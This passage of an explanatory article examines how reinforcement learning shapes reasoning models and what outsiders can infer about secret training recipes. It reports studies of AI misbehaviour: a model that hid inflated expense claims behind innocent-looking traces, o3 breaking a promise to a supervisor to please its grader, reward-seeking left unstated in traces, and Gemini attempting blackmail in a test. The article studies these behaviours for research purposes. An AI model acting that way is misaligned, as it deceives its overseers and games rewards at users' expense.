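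If 30% of the traces are sound, α is 0.95 and β is 0.1, sound traces get an average advantage of +1.24 and unsound ones −0.53. Training then favours sound reasoning, even though no one grades the reasoning. The advantage of sound traces shrinks as β approaches α, for example on multiple-choice questions or when a shortcut usually works. It turns negative when cheating earns reward more reliably than honest work, as it did with the fake tests in Ward and colleagues' numbers game.

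*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* found shortcuts of this kind on two puzzles: scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing sequence of numbers that can be picked, in order, from a list. Training raised the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics.

Wen's result is the best direct evidence that rewarded reasoning can become sounder, but it relies on a language model to judge the traces. The judge can approve a bad trace, and with a thousand attempts per problem it has many chances to do so. These mistakes could raise the base model's score as well as the trained model's, so they don't obviously explain the gap between the two.

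### Counting successes

Part of this dispute is about what it means for a base model to "have" an ability, since a language model gives almost any trace some tiny probability. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) asked how likely an action must already be for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

They trained tiny models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, so they knew everything the models had seen. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. In a few puzzles the lock has changed, the key never works and the player needs a hammer. A failed key looks the same in both cases. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after *k* failures is:

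$$P(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

The probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching is better once it passes about 44%, so the best player tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer about as often as this formula suggests, because the players in their training data had done so. Rewarding the models for winning made their more common choice in each situation even more common. After one failure, they now chose the hammer 10% of the time instead of 22%, and after two failures, 77% instead of 56%.

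When the researchers made timely switching rare in the original data, the model usually learned to switch for either all nine pairs of obstacles and tools in a training run or none of them. Of 210 runs, 138 produced a model that switched for none of the pairs, 53 produced one that switched for all nine, and only 19 produced one that switched for some.

Before training, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the base model to calculate how many groups to expect over the whole run with at least one attempt that switched and won. They could predict from this number whether the model would learn to switch. With about 10 such groups expected, it learned to switch in one run in ten. With 35, it did so in half the runs, and with 80, in nine out of ten.

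The count is of groups because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, and a second successful attempt in the same group adds little. Splitting the same number of attempts into groups of 256 instead of 4 cut the share of successful runs from nine in ten to one in ten. Going through the same 400 problems eight times instead of once then raised it to ten in ten. None of 90 runs learned the switch when the original data showed it in at most one of 232 decisions made after two failures. At the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 further runs learned it with four or eight times as much training.

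So an experiment that finds no new abilities may have stopped too early. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine pairs during training, yet its probability of switching on that pair rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general rule from the other pairs. The numbers are consistent with either a new ability or an old habit applied more widely.

The exact threshold won't carry over to large models. Most of the models in the study had about 10.7 million weights, and they chose actions without writing a reasoning trace. Even among them, the learning rate and the model's size changed how many successful groups a run needed. But the result suggests why the order of problems could matter. Early successes on easier problems could make a method common enough for training to reinforce it on harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning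 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a planned sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

### Words that accompany success

Even a sound trace can contain words that don't help the model reach the answer. Reinforcement learning applies the reward to every token, so a useless phrase becomes more common if attempts with it have a higher average reward than attempts without it, and less common if they have a lower one, as with agreement in the sycophancy study. That difference doesn't show how leaving the phrase out would affect the reward. In the pens problem, suppose the model tends to write "let me picture the shop" in the same traces where it divides by three, because it learned both from the same kind of worked example. Training will then reinforce the phrase along with the division. Pure coincidences should mostly cancel out over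 many problems, but a lasting association like this won't.

Some AI safety researchers call the result "vestigial reasoning", after organs that have lost their function. In one toy task they cite, a model approves or rejects loan applications under a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians. After training, the model gave mostly the same answers when the experimenters stopped it from writing a trace. In another informal experiment, a model received more reward for larger expense claims but was penalized for openly planning to lie. It learned to inflate the claims while writing innocent-looking traces, and it kept inflating them when the experimenter deleted the traces.

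Both tasks are easy enough for a model to do without writing anything down. On a long maths problem, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so much of the trace probably matters. The loan experiment still shows that a sensible-looking trace may not show how the model reached its answer.

A length penalty should remove some useless words, but models don't always save tokens sensibly. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with such a penalty, and the model's traces get more clipped as they go on. In a puzzle about animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg", although "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand but would have taken 89 written out in full. The model seems to be imitating people's hurried notes, which save keystrokes, instead of developing an efficient code.

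OpenAI's o3 may show vestigial words on a much larger scale. Its traces include strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and on some tests "overshadow" appears in them up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. Such words could have become common because they happened to appear in successful traces.

The timing is evidence against this explanation for the repeated strings. Researchers who studied earlier versions of o3 report that the repetition came almost entirely from safety training, which included fine-tuning on traces and took place after the main reinforcement learning. The traces already used familiar words in unfamiliar senses before that stage, so the explanation may still hold for the odd vocabulary. Other developers' models, including some more capable than o3, seem to use much less of this vocabulary, so it may result from how OpenAI trained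 this one family of models.

### Reasoning about the grader

A model can also earn its reward by working out what the grader rewards and producing it. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, the outputs look the same as those of a model that aims to do the task well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell these two kinds of model apart. The paper comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

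They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is hacking the reward even if it never considers the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

Their method changes what a model believes:

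1. The researchers write a set of fictional papers, news articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards one way of doing something and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority may be the user or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They write a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare their behaviour.

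One pair of preferences concerns two ways to write the same Python code, list comprehensions and for-loops. If a model only learned that comprehensions please graders, it might use more of them because it assumed users liked them too, or because it had just read so much about them. Setting the grader against another authority makes these explanations less likely. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the measure as a difference between two rates. With *f* for the feature, *G* for the grader and *D* for the other authority, it is:

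$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first rate is how often the model shows the feature when it believes the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't. The second is how often it does so when it believes the reverse.

The team applied this to several stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training continued, while gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little.

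In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without the tool.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version often wrote in its trace that it was choosing what the grader rewarded, but not every case shows up in the traces. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they acted to please the grader without discussing it.

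As a check, the team measured a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method also identified the right authority in models the team had trained to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. More capable models may be harder to measure. In one example, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between user and grader as a test and followed the user.

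Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a page listing its work, summarises the result as "production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking". The study's evidence is narrower, since it comes from one company's run without the safety training that the released o3 received, and the size of the trend varied between tests.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, so it can't rule out a weaker effect. But it is a reason not to assume that every model trained with checkers becomes a reward-seeker.

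### Predicting which habits will spread

Olmo 3 trained on four broad kinds of prompt, and OpenAI's runs may well be more varied. That could explain the different results if *Physics of RL* is right that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. The argument rests on a mathematical toy model. A trick for spreadsheets doesn't raise the reward on maths problems, but working out what the grader checks could raise it on both. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer than task-specific tricks and still take over if the training is diverse enough. A toy model alone can't settle the question, and the two training runs differ in many other ways.

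Developers would like to predict such changes before they spend money on a run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics. For a behaviour that appears in a share *q* of attempts and has an average advantage of *Ā*, the change per batch in the logarithm of its weight is:

$$\Delta = c\, q\, \bar A$$

Here *c* is a constant for the training recipe. If attempts with the behaviour score *g* standard deviations above the others, *Ā* equals (1 − *q*)*g*, because the advantages in a group average zero. The change is then *cq*(1 − *q*)*g*. For the same *g*, the change is about 25 times as large for a behaviour found in half of all attempts as for one found in 1% of them.

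The Beam developers compared predicted and actual changes across 318 training runs. They found that a model's behaviour after fine-tuning helped predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, though a behaviour's frequency could still change dramatically. Adding the behaviour's advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. A developer could therefore measure a behaviour's frequency and advantage in the fine-tuned model to look for unwanted habits that the reward is likely to spread.

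The formula doesn't explain why a behaviour scores well, though. The behaviour could earn the reward itself, or just accompany something else that does, like the phrase about the shop. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this question with Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several training pipelines and models. Until now, researchers have mostly argued about these pressures qualitatively. Apollo Research wants to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can change the training that causes a trait instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards.

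## What outsiders can infer about a secret recipe

Researchers need access to a model's training run to measure how a habit spreads during it, and for most leading models only the developer has that access. Everyone else has to infer how a model was trained from announcements, prices and the model's behaviour, which is hard. In late 2024, several well-informed people published detailed guesses about how OpenAI's o1 and o3 worked, and later evidence undermined some of those guesses.

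### What OpenAI said about o1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said little about training. It said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct its mistakes and abandon approaches that weren't working, and that results improved with more training and more time to think, but it didn't say what earned a reward.

The announcement shows that OpenAI had a learned scorer. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt at each, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a "learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 attempts. A learned scorer also helped choose which programs a version of o1 submitted to a programming contest. So OpenAI could score finished attempts, but this doesn't show that it used the same scorer to give rewards during training.

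Another OpenAI statement, from its September announcement about o1, would have misled outsiders about fine-tuning if they took it literally. OpenAI wrote that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the trace, because it wanted to be able to monitor what the model was thinking. Yet in the same announcement, it credited o1's better safety results to teaching the model OpenAI's rules and how to reason about them. The deliberative alignment paper, published three months later, suggests how to reconcile the two. Fine-tuning taught the model to discuss the rules in its traces, while the reward in the later reinforcement learning reportedly depended only on the answer.

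Three of the researchers said more in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Akkaya said that reinforcement learning had trained the o1 models to think. Lightman, who had led OpenAI's earlier study of step scores, said the team had built several special-purpose systems for maths before one model trained with the new method beat them all. In its traces, the model wrote things like "Wait, this is wrong" and then looked for another approach. He hadn't expected that from a model that only predicts one token after another.

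His account suggests that nobody programmed the backtracking in, but the fine-tuning data may still have included examples of it. He also mentioned "a bunch of fixes and changes" to the method without saying what they were.

### The guess that o1 was searching

Many outsiders thought o1 must be running a search, in which a model proposes several next steps, a scorer rates them, and the model continues from the most promising ones. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, chose its moves with one such method, Monte Carlo tree search.

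Soon after o1's launch, Lambert made one of the most detailed cases for search in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, a post on his newsletter, Interconnects. He wrote that o1 was "definitely" trained with a search algorithm based on reinforcement learning. He guessed that part of the reward came from scoring individual steps, and that o1 generated and rated several candidates for each step the user saw in summary. He also thought OpenAI had probably paid skilled annotators to write example traces.

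Lambert had three pieces of evidence. First, OpenAI had published a plot of o1's accuracy rising smoothly with the computing spent on each answer, which suggested that its engineers could adjust that computing through a setting such as the number of candidates per step. Second, the price was high, at $60 per million output tokens and $15 per million input tokens, and the input price matched that of Anthropic's large Claude 3 Opus. Lambert doubted that o1 was bigger than GPT-4o, so he inferred that something other than model size accounted for the extra computing. Third, the few traces OpenAI had released were rambling and included expressions of doubt and changes of direction, whereas ordinary language models tended to stick with a mistake once they had made it.

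None of this is strong evidence. A price reflects what customers will pay as well as what the product costs to run. An OpenAI representative had also told developers that o1 was a model and "not a system", which counts against a separate, hidden scorer. Lambert reported the remark but thought it might be incomplete.

### Why Lambert changed his mind

On 4 December 2024 he published a very different account, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. In this account, o1 writes one long trace, a program checks the result, and reinforcement learning uses that check to train the model. The training uses no tree search and no reward for each step.

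A lecture by Sasha Rush had prompted the rethink. Rush listed four candidate ingredients for a model like o1: guessing and checking, scoring each step, search in the style of DeepMind's game-playing programs, and learning to correct mistakes. Lambert asked whether guessing, checking and correcting would be enough without step scores or search.

He then found a way to get OpenAI's plot without a setting that controls how long the model's attempts are. The method is to sample many attempts at each test question, sort them into bins by length, and plot the average accuracy in each bin. If longer attempts succeed more often, the curve rises. Each bin needs enough attempts at every question, because otherwise the long bins would contain mostly hard questions. OpenAI never said how it made the plot, so this only shows that the plot is compatible with a model that writes a single trace.

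Lambert's most direct evidence came from his own work. His team had trained a model called Tülu 3 with rewards for checkable results, and had left some runs going for longer than was useful. The model started writing "wait, let me check that" several times in one trace, even though the training involved no search.

He still expected that, besides checking answers, OpenAI would have language models look through failed attempts, find the step that went wrong and suggest a better one to continue from. He also thought step scores might have helped create early training examples.

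DeepSeek-R1 appeared the following month. Lambert, writing in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, called it the true replication of o1. R1's developers had tried step scores and Monte Carlo tree search and listed both as unsuccessful. R1 showed that simple rewards were enough to build a model of this kind, but OpenAI could still have used something more complicated.

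### o3 and 57 million tokens per puzzle

The argument started again on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI previewed o3. François Chollet had tested it in advance on ARC-AGI, the collection of visual puzzles he created, and it scored far above earlier models. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he proposed that o3 searches through possible reasoning traces while it answers, "presumably guided by some kind of evaluator model" and perhaps in a way similar to tree search. He also wrote that the system relied on "expert-labeled, human-generated" traces.

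Chollet said outsiders could only speculate about how o3 worked. But he treated search as a fact when he explained why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, saying that o3 had to explore an enormous number of paths.

His own figures allow a simpler explanation. ARC Prize ran 100 semi-private puzzles at two settings:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Total tokens | Tokens per attempt | Score |
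|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 33.5 million | about 56,000 | 75.7% |
| High compute | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 | 87.5% |

The number of tokens o3 used is not evidence of a tree search. At the high setting it used 57 million tokens per puzzle because it made 1,024 attempts of about 56,000 tokens each. Those attempts were no longer than the ones at the low setting, and 56,000 tokens is a plausible length for one trace, since DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536. On the 400 public puzzles, attempts averaged about 46,000 tokens at the low setting and only 23,000 at the high setting. These figures don't rule out a search within each attempt. o3 also needed some way to choose among the 1,024 answers, which could have been a learned scorer.

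Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, contradicted the search theory the same day. He posted that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL" and that o3 came from scaling up the reinforcement learning, as Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind called combining search with current reinforcement learning a "dead end", but he worked for a competitor, so his comment is an opinion about research and not evidence about o3. Lambert kept his revised view. The chapter list for the audio version of his launch post, Interconnects' *(Voiceover) OpenAI's o3*, includes the phrase "still no tree search".

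The claim about human experts is harder to check because Chollet gave no source for it. In his December post, Lambert quotes OpenAI as describing an "aha" moment when a model that had improved its own traces through reinforcement learning did better than one trained on traces written by people. Human traces are therefore unlikely to be the main training data. A small starting set is still possible; R1 had one, which annotators had partly rewritten.

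OpenAI had trained the o3 it previewed in December on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. It later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, so anyone who used the December results to infer the released model's recipe was studying the wrong model.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

A model's behaviour doesn't determine the reward that produced it, so outsiders can't identify the reward from behaviour alone, however well they guess. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. Its basic difficulty, which Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), is that many rewards make any given behaviour optimal. One of them is a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviours are equally good.

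Some of the ambiguity is harmless. GRPO's group comparison cancels out the scale of the rewards, so giving 3 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one trains a model exactly as giving 1 and 0 does. Even someone who watched every update to the weights couldn't tell which scale the developer had used.

The same thing can happen with step scores, which matters more for the argument about o1. Let *V_k* be the model's chance of reaching the right answer after step *k*. *V*_0 is the chance before it writes anything, and after the last step *V_K* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. If each step's score is the change it makes to this chance, the scores for a whole trace add up to:

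$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_K - V_0$$

All the middle terms cancel. What remains is the ordinary reward for a right answer, minus a constant for the question.

In the pens example, suppose the model has a 50% chance of success at the start and a 90% chance after writing "12/3 = 4". Each step's score is the change in that chance, so trace A's two steps score +0.4 and +0.1, a total of 0.5. Trace C has the same first step but a mistake in the second, so its steps score +0.4 and −0.9, a total of −0.5. The gap between A and C is 1, the same as when a checker looks only at the answer. Attaching each score to its own step may make training faster, but the best behaviour is the same. Labels for whether a step is *correct* don't cancel out like this, so training on them could give the model different habits.

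In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards remain possible given different kinds of evidence. Changes like the one above, called potential shaping, are among those that leave the best behaviour the same. They also showed that perfect behaviour reveals less about the reward than imperfect behaviour in which worse mistakes are rarer, because how often each mistake occurs shows how much it matters.

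Real training adds another difficulty because it covers only some situations. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known example in which a game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. During training, an observer couldn't have told whether the goal was to get the coin or to go right.

### Habits that no reward taught

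Some of a model's habits also predate reinforcement learning. Small Qwen models already checked their work and backtracked before being rewarded for it, and some Qwen models improve even with random rewards.

Other habits come from a teacher model, which writes the examples used to fine-tune another model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three odd traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. It expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. By comparing Gemini's training with that of the open model Olmo, they traced the blackmail and the date confusion largely to the teacher model.

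Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed both traits, but deleting the same prompts did not. Engels and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind and could rerun parts of the training, still don't know exactly which examples carry the traits. No reward was involved here, but an outsider who saw Gemini attempt blackmail might well blame a badly designed one.

### How little one observation settles

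A small calculation shows what this does to a guess about o1. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose three recipes seem equally likely beforehand, and that each would produce a model that often corrects itself with the probability shown:

| Recipe | Before | Chance of frequent self-correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 33% | 0.9 | 36% |
| Reward for the answer and each step | 33% | 0.9 | 36% |
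| Copying traces written by experts | 33% | 0.7 | 28% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The three recipes start out equally probable, so each one's new probability is its chance of producing the behaviour divided by the sum of all three chances, which gives 0.9/2.5 = 0.36 or 0.7/2.5 = 0.28. Seeing the model correct itself therefore moves each probability only slightly from its starting value of 1/3.

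After ten independent observations with these same chances, the probability of copying would fall to about 4%, and the two reward recipes would be at 48% each. No number of further observations like these could tell the two reward recipes apart.

Lambert's change of mind fits the same rule. In September he thought a model without search was unlikely to backtrack. If he had put the chance at 0.1, against 0.9 for a model with search, seeing o1 backtrack would have moved him from even odds to 90% in favour of search. Tülu 3 showed him that plain reinforcement learning could also produce backtracking. If the chance is 0.9 with or without search, the same traces leave the odds even. He had learned nothing new about o1 itself, but he could no longer treat its backtracking as evidence of search.

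### Which evidence to trust

Some kinds of evidence about secret training are much better than others. This table puts the most informative first:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | That a particular reward or grader was part of a particular run | How the rest of the run worked |
| Official statements | Which methods a developer admits to or rules out | What the developer left out, or whether practice matched policy |
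| Open replications | That a published recipe is enough to get a result | That the secret recipe was the same |
| Behavioural tests | What the model has learned to do | Which data or reward taught it |
| Summaries of traces | Roughly what the model considered | The wording that training reinforced |

Incident reports rank first as evidence because they are specific and the developer usually has little to gain from them. Without the GPT-4o incident, the public might never have learned that OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up clicks. When developers reported that graders had read traces by mistake, they named the models involved and, in two cases, gave the share of training affected. These reports also showed that a company can depart from its stated policy without noticing. However, incident reports cover only problems the company discovered.

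General statements, such as OpenAI's sentence about policy compliance, are less useful than they look. A denial such as McAleese's is stronger evidence, because colleagues would know if it were false. But McAleese's phrase "just an LLM trained with RL" rules out a separate search system without revealing what the reinforcement learning rewarded.

Open replications have to work without the original lab's private information. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tries to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that a model that learned to cheat on code also misbehaved elsewhere. Its researchers didn't know the details of Anthropic's training or have Claude's weights, so they couldn't tell in advance whether the result would hold for other models.

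Replications are also falling behind. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk given in November, Lambert (2026) showed SemiAnalysis's estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share used for initial training on text prediction fell from 67% to 7%, while the share used for later training rose from 5% to 55%. Tasks have grown longer too. In one day of a Microsoft training run, the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. A university group that trains a small model on short maths problems is now testing something quite different from what the companies do.

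Recipes have also changed quickly, so a correct guess goes out of date. Lambert describes the 2026 pattern as training many specialist models and merging them, as DeepSeek did for V4. He lists the latest GPT models as another example but cites no OpenAI document, so outsiders should treat that claim as an informed guess, like those about o1.

Behavioural tests work best when training leaves a distinctive mark. *In harmony with gpt-oss* gives an example. OpenAI had published scores for its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b using tools, but hadn't said which tools, so nobody could reproduce the scores. The researchers prompted the model without describing any tools, and it consistently called certain ones anyway, evidently those it had used in training. They built a matching set-up and reproduced the scores. Rewards are harder to infer this way because the model's output doesn't name them, and,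 as the pens example shows, two quite different rewards can favour the same text.

Summaries of traces are the weakest evidence, although they look the most revealing. A model wrote the summaries of o1's traces. OpenAI also trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from its trace in the answer, so the answer's account of the reasoning is also partly a product of training. The complete traces in the o1 announcement are more informative, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

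### Repeating OpenAI's beneficial-trait training

A replication published on 7 December 2026 shows how much the starting model can matter. In OpenAI's original study from June, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of this material into an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run and compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing but no trait data.

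The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour outside health, and training with no health or science conversations still improved the health scores. The model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, although it still responded to helpful ones.

The study's evidence on resistance to harmful fine-tuning is less convincing. The team compared the trained model with one that had been through no reinforcement learning at all. The trained model was more resistant, but ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate the two effects. Several of the 53 tests also measure similar things, so they aren't 53 independent confirmations.

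OpenAI didn't release the conversations or the training environments, so Samyani and Jozdien made their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). They trained gpt-oss-20b with GRPO for 100 steps, using 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt, for a total of 51,200 attempts. Like OpenAI, they found that the traits improved in subjects outside the training data, as did scores on separate alignment tests and resistance to hostile prompts. They released their code, data and trained models.

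Then they tried two other open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small, and got much weaker results. They suggest that their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models anything, and that newer models may have had less room to improve.

The model on which the replication worked is OpenAI's own, so its earlier training may have resembled that of the model in the original study, which could have made it respond in the same way. If so, the success is weaker evidence about models in general. It's also unclear how closely the new conversations resemble OpenAI's, so the replication supports the claim that this kind of training can work but doesn't show what OpenAI's data contained.

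OpenAI and Apollo Research found reward-seeking in o3, but vigji couldn't find it in Olmo 3. A failed replication on a different model can mean that the original finding was wrong, that it holds only for some models, or that the replication left out an important part of the original training recipe. Outsiders usually can't tell which explanation is right when the recipe is secret.

### Anthropic's accusation against three rivals

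Developers sometimes learn about each other's recipes from their own server logs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, gradings, politically safe rewrites |
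| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, later reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total, but its alleged requests reveal the most about training. Some prompts gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind it. The result would be a reconstruction, not Claude's actual trace, much like the summaries GPT-5-mini wrote after seeing the answers. Other prompts had Claude grade outputs against written criteria, serving as a reward model. Claude's grades would then influence which attempts DeepSeek's model learned to repeat, even if that model never copied Claude's text.

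Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

These logs can show what someone asked and what Claude replied, but not what happened to the replies afterwards. DeepSeek's V4 recipe uses graders with written criteria, so gradings from Claude would have been useful, but Anthropic doesn't show that any of them went into V4. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it sells a competing product and uses the same statement to argue for export controls on chips.

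Anthropic calls distillation a common and legitimate method, but objects to fake accounts and copying by competitors. Fortune (2026) asked where this leaves the line between theft and standard industry practice. It also wrote that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's statement mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

DeepSeek had earlier answered a similar charge, that it had copied OpenAI. According to Scientific American's report on the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its base model had read web pages that may have included AI-generated text. A researcher at Hugging Face said other labs' replications suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without such copying, which makes the denial plausible but can't confirm it.

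If companies train on each other's outputs, it is even harder for outsiders to infer what each one rewarded. Two models may share a habit because their developers rewarded the same thing, or because one learned it from the other's outputs.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union and California both require some disclosure about training data, and neither requires developers to publish their rewards.

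Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, including which AI models produced the synthetic data. A company that fine-tuned on another model's traces should therefore have to name that model, which most companies haven't done voluntarily. The template doesn't cover how the company filtered the traces or how many were wrong.

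The Act comes closer to covering rewards in an annex on technical documentation, which requires providers to record their training methods, their main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Regulators can request this document, but the public has no right to see it.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points, whether the data contains personal information, and whether they used synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers collections of reasoning traces. But a general description is enough to comply, and developers don't have to disclose their reward rules, because those aren't datasets.

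Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, such as deaths, injuries or a model deceiving its developer in dangerous ways. Accidentally letting a grader read traces isn't one of the listed incidents, so the companies that disclosed this error in 2026 did so by choice.

Outsiders can't use the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index to learn which attempts a company's graders reward, because even a company with a high score could keep that secret.
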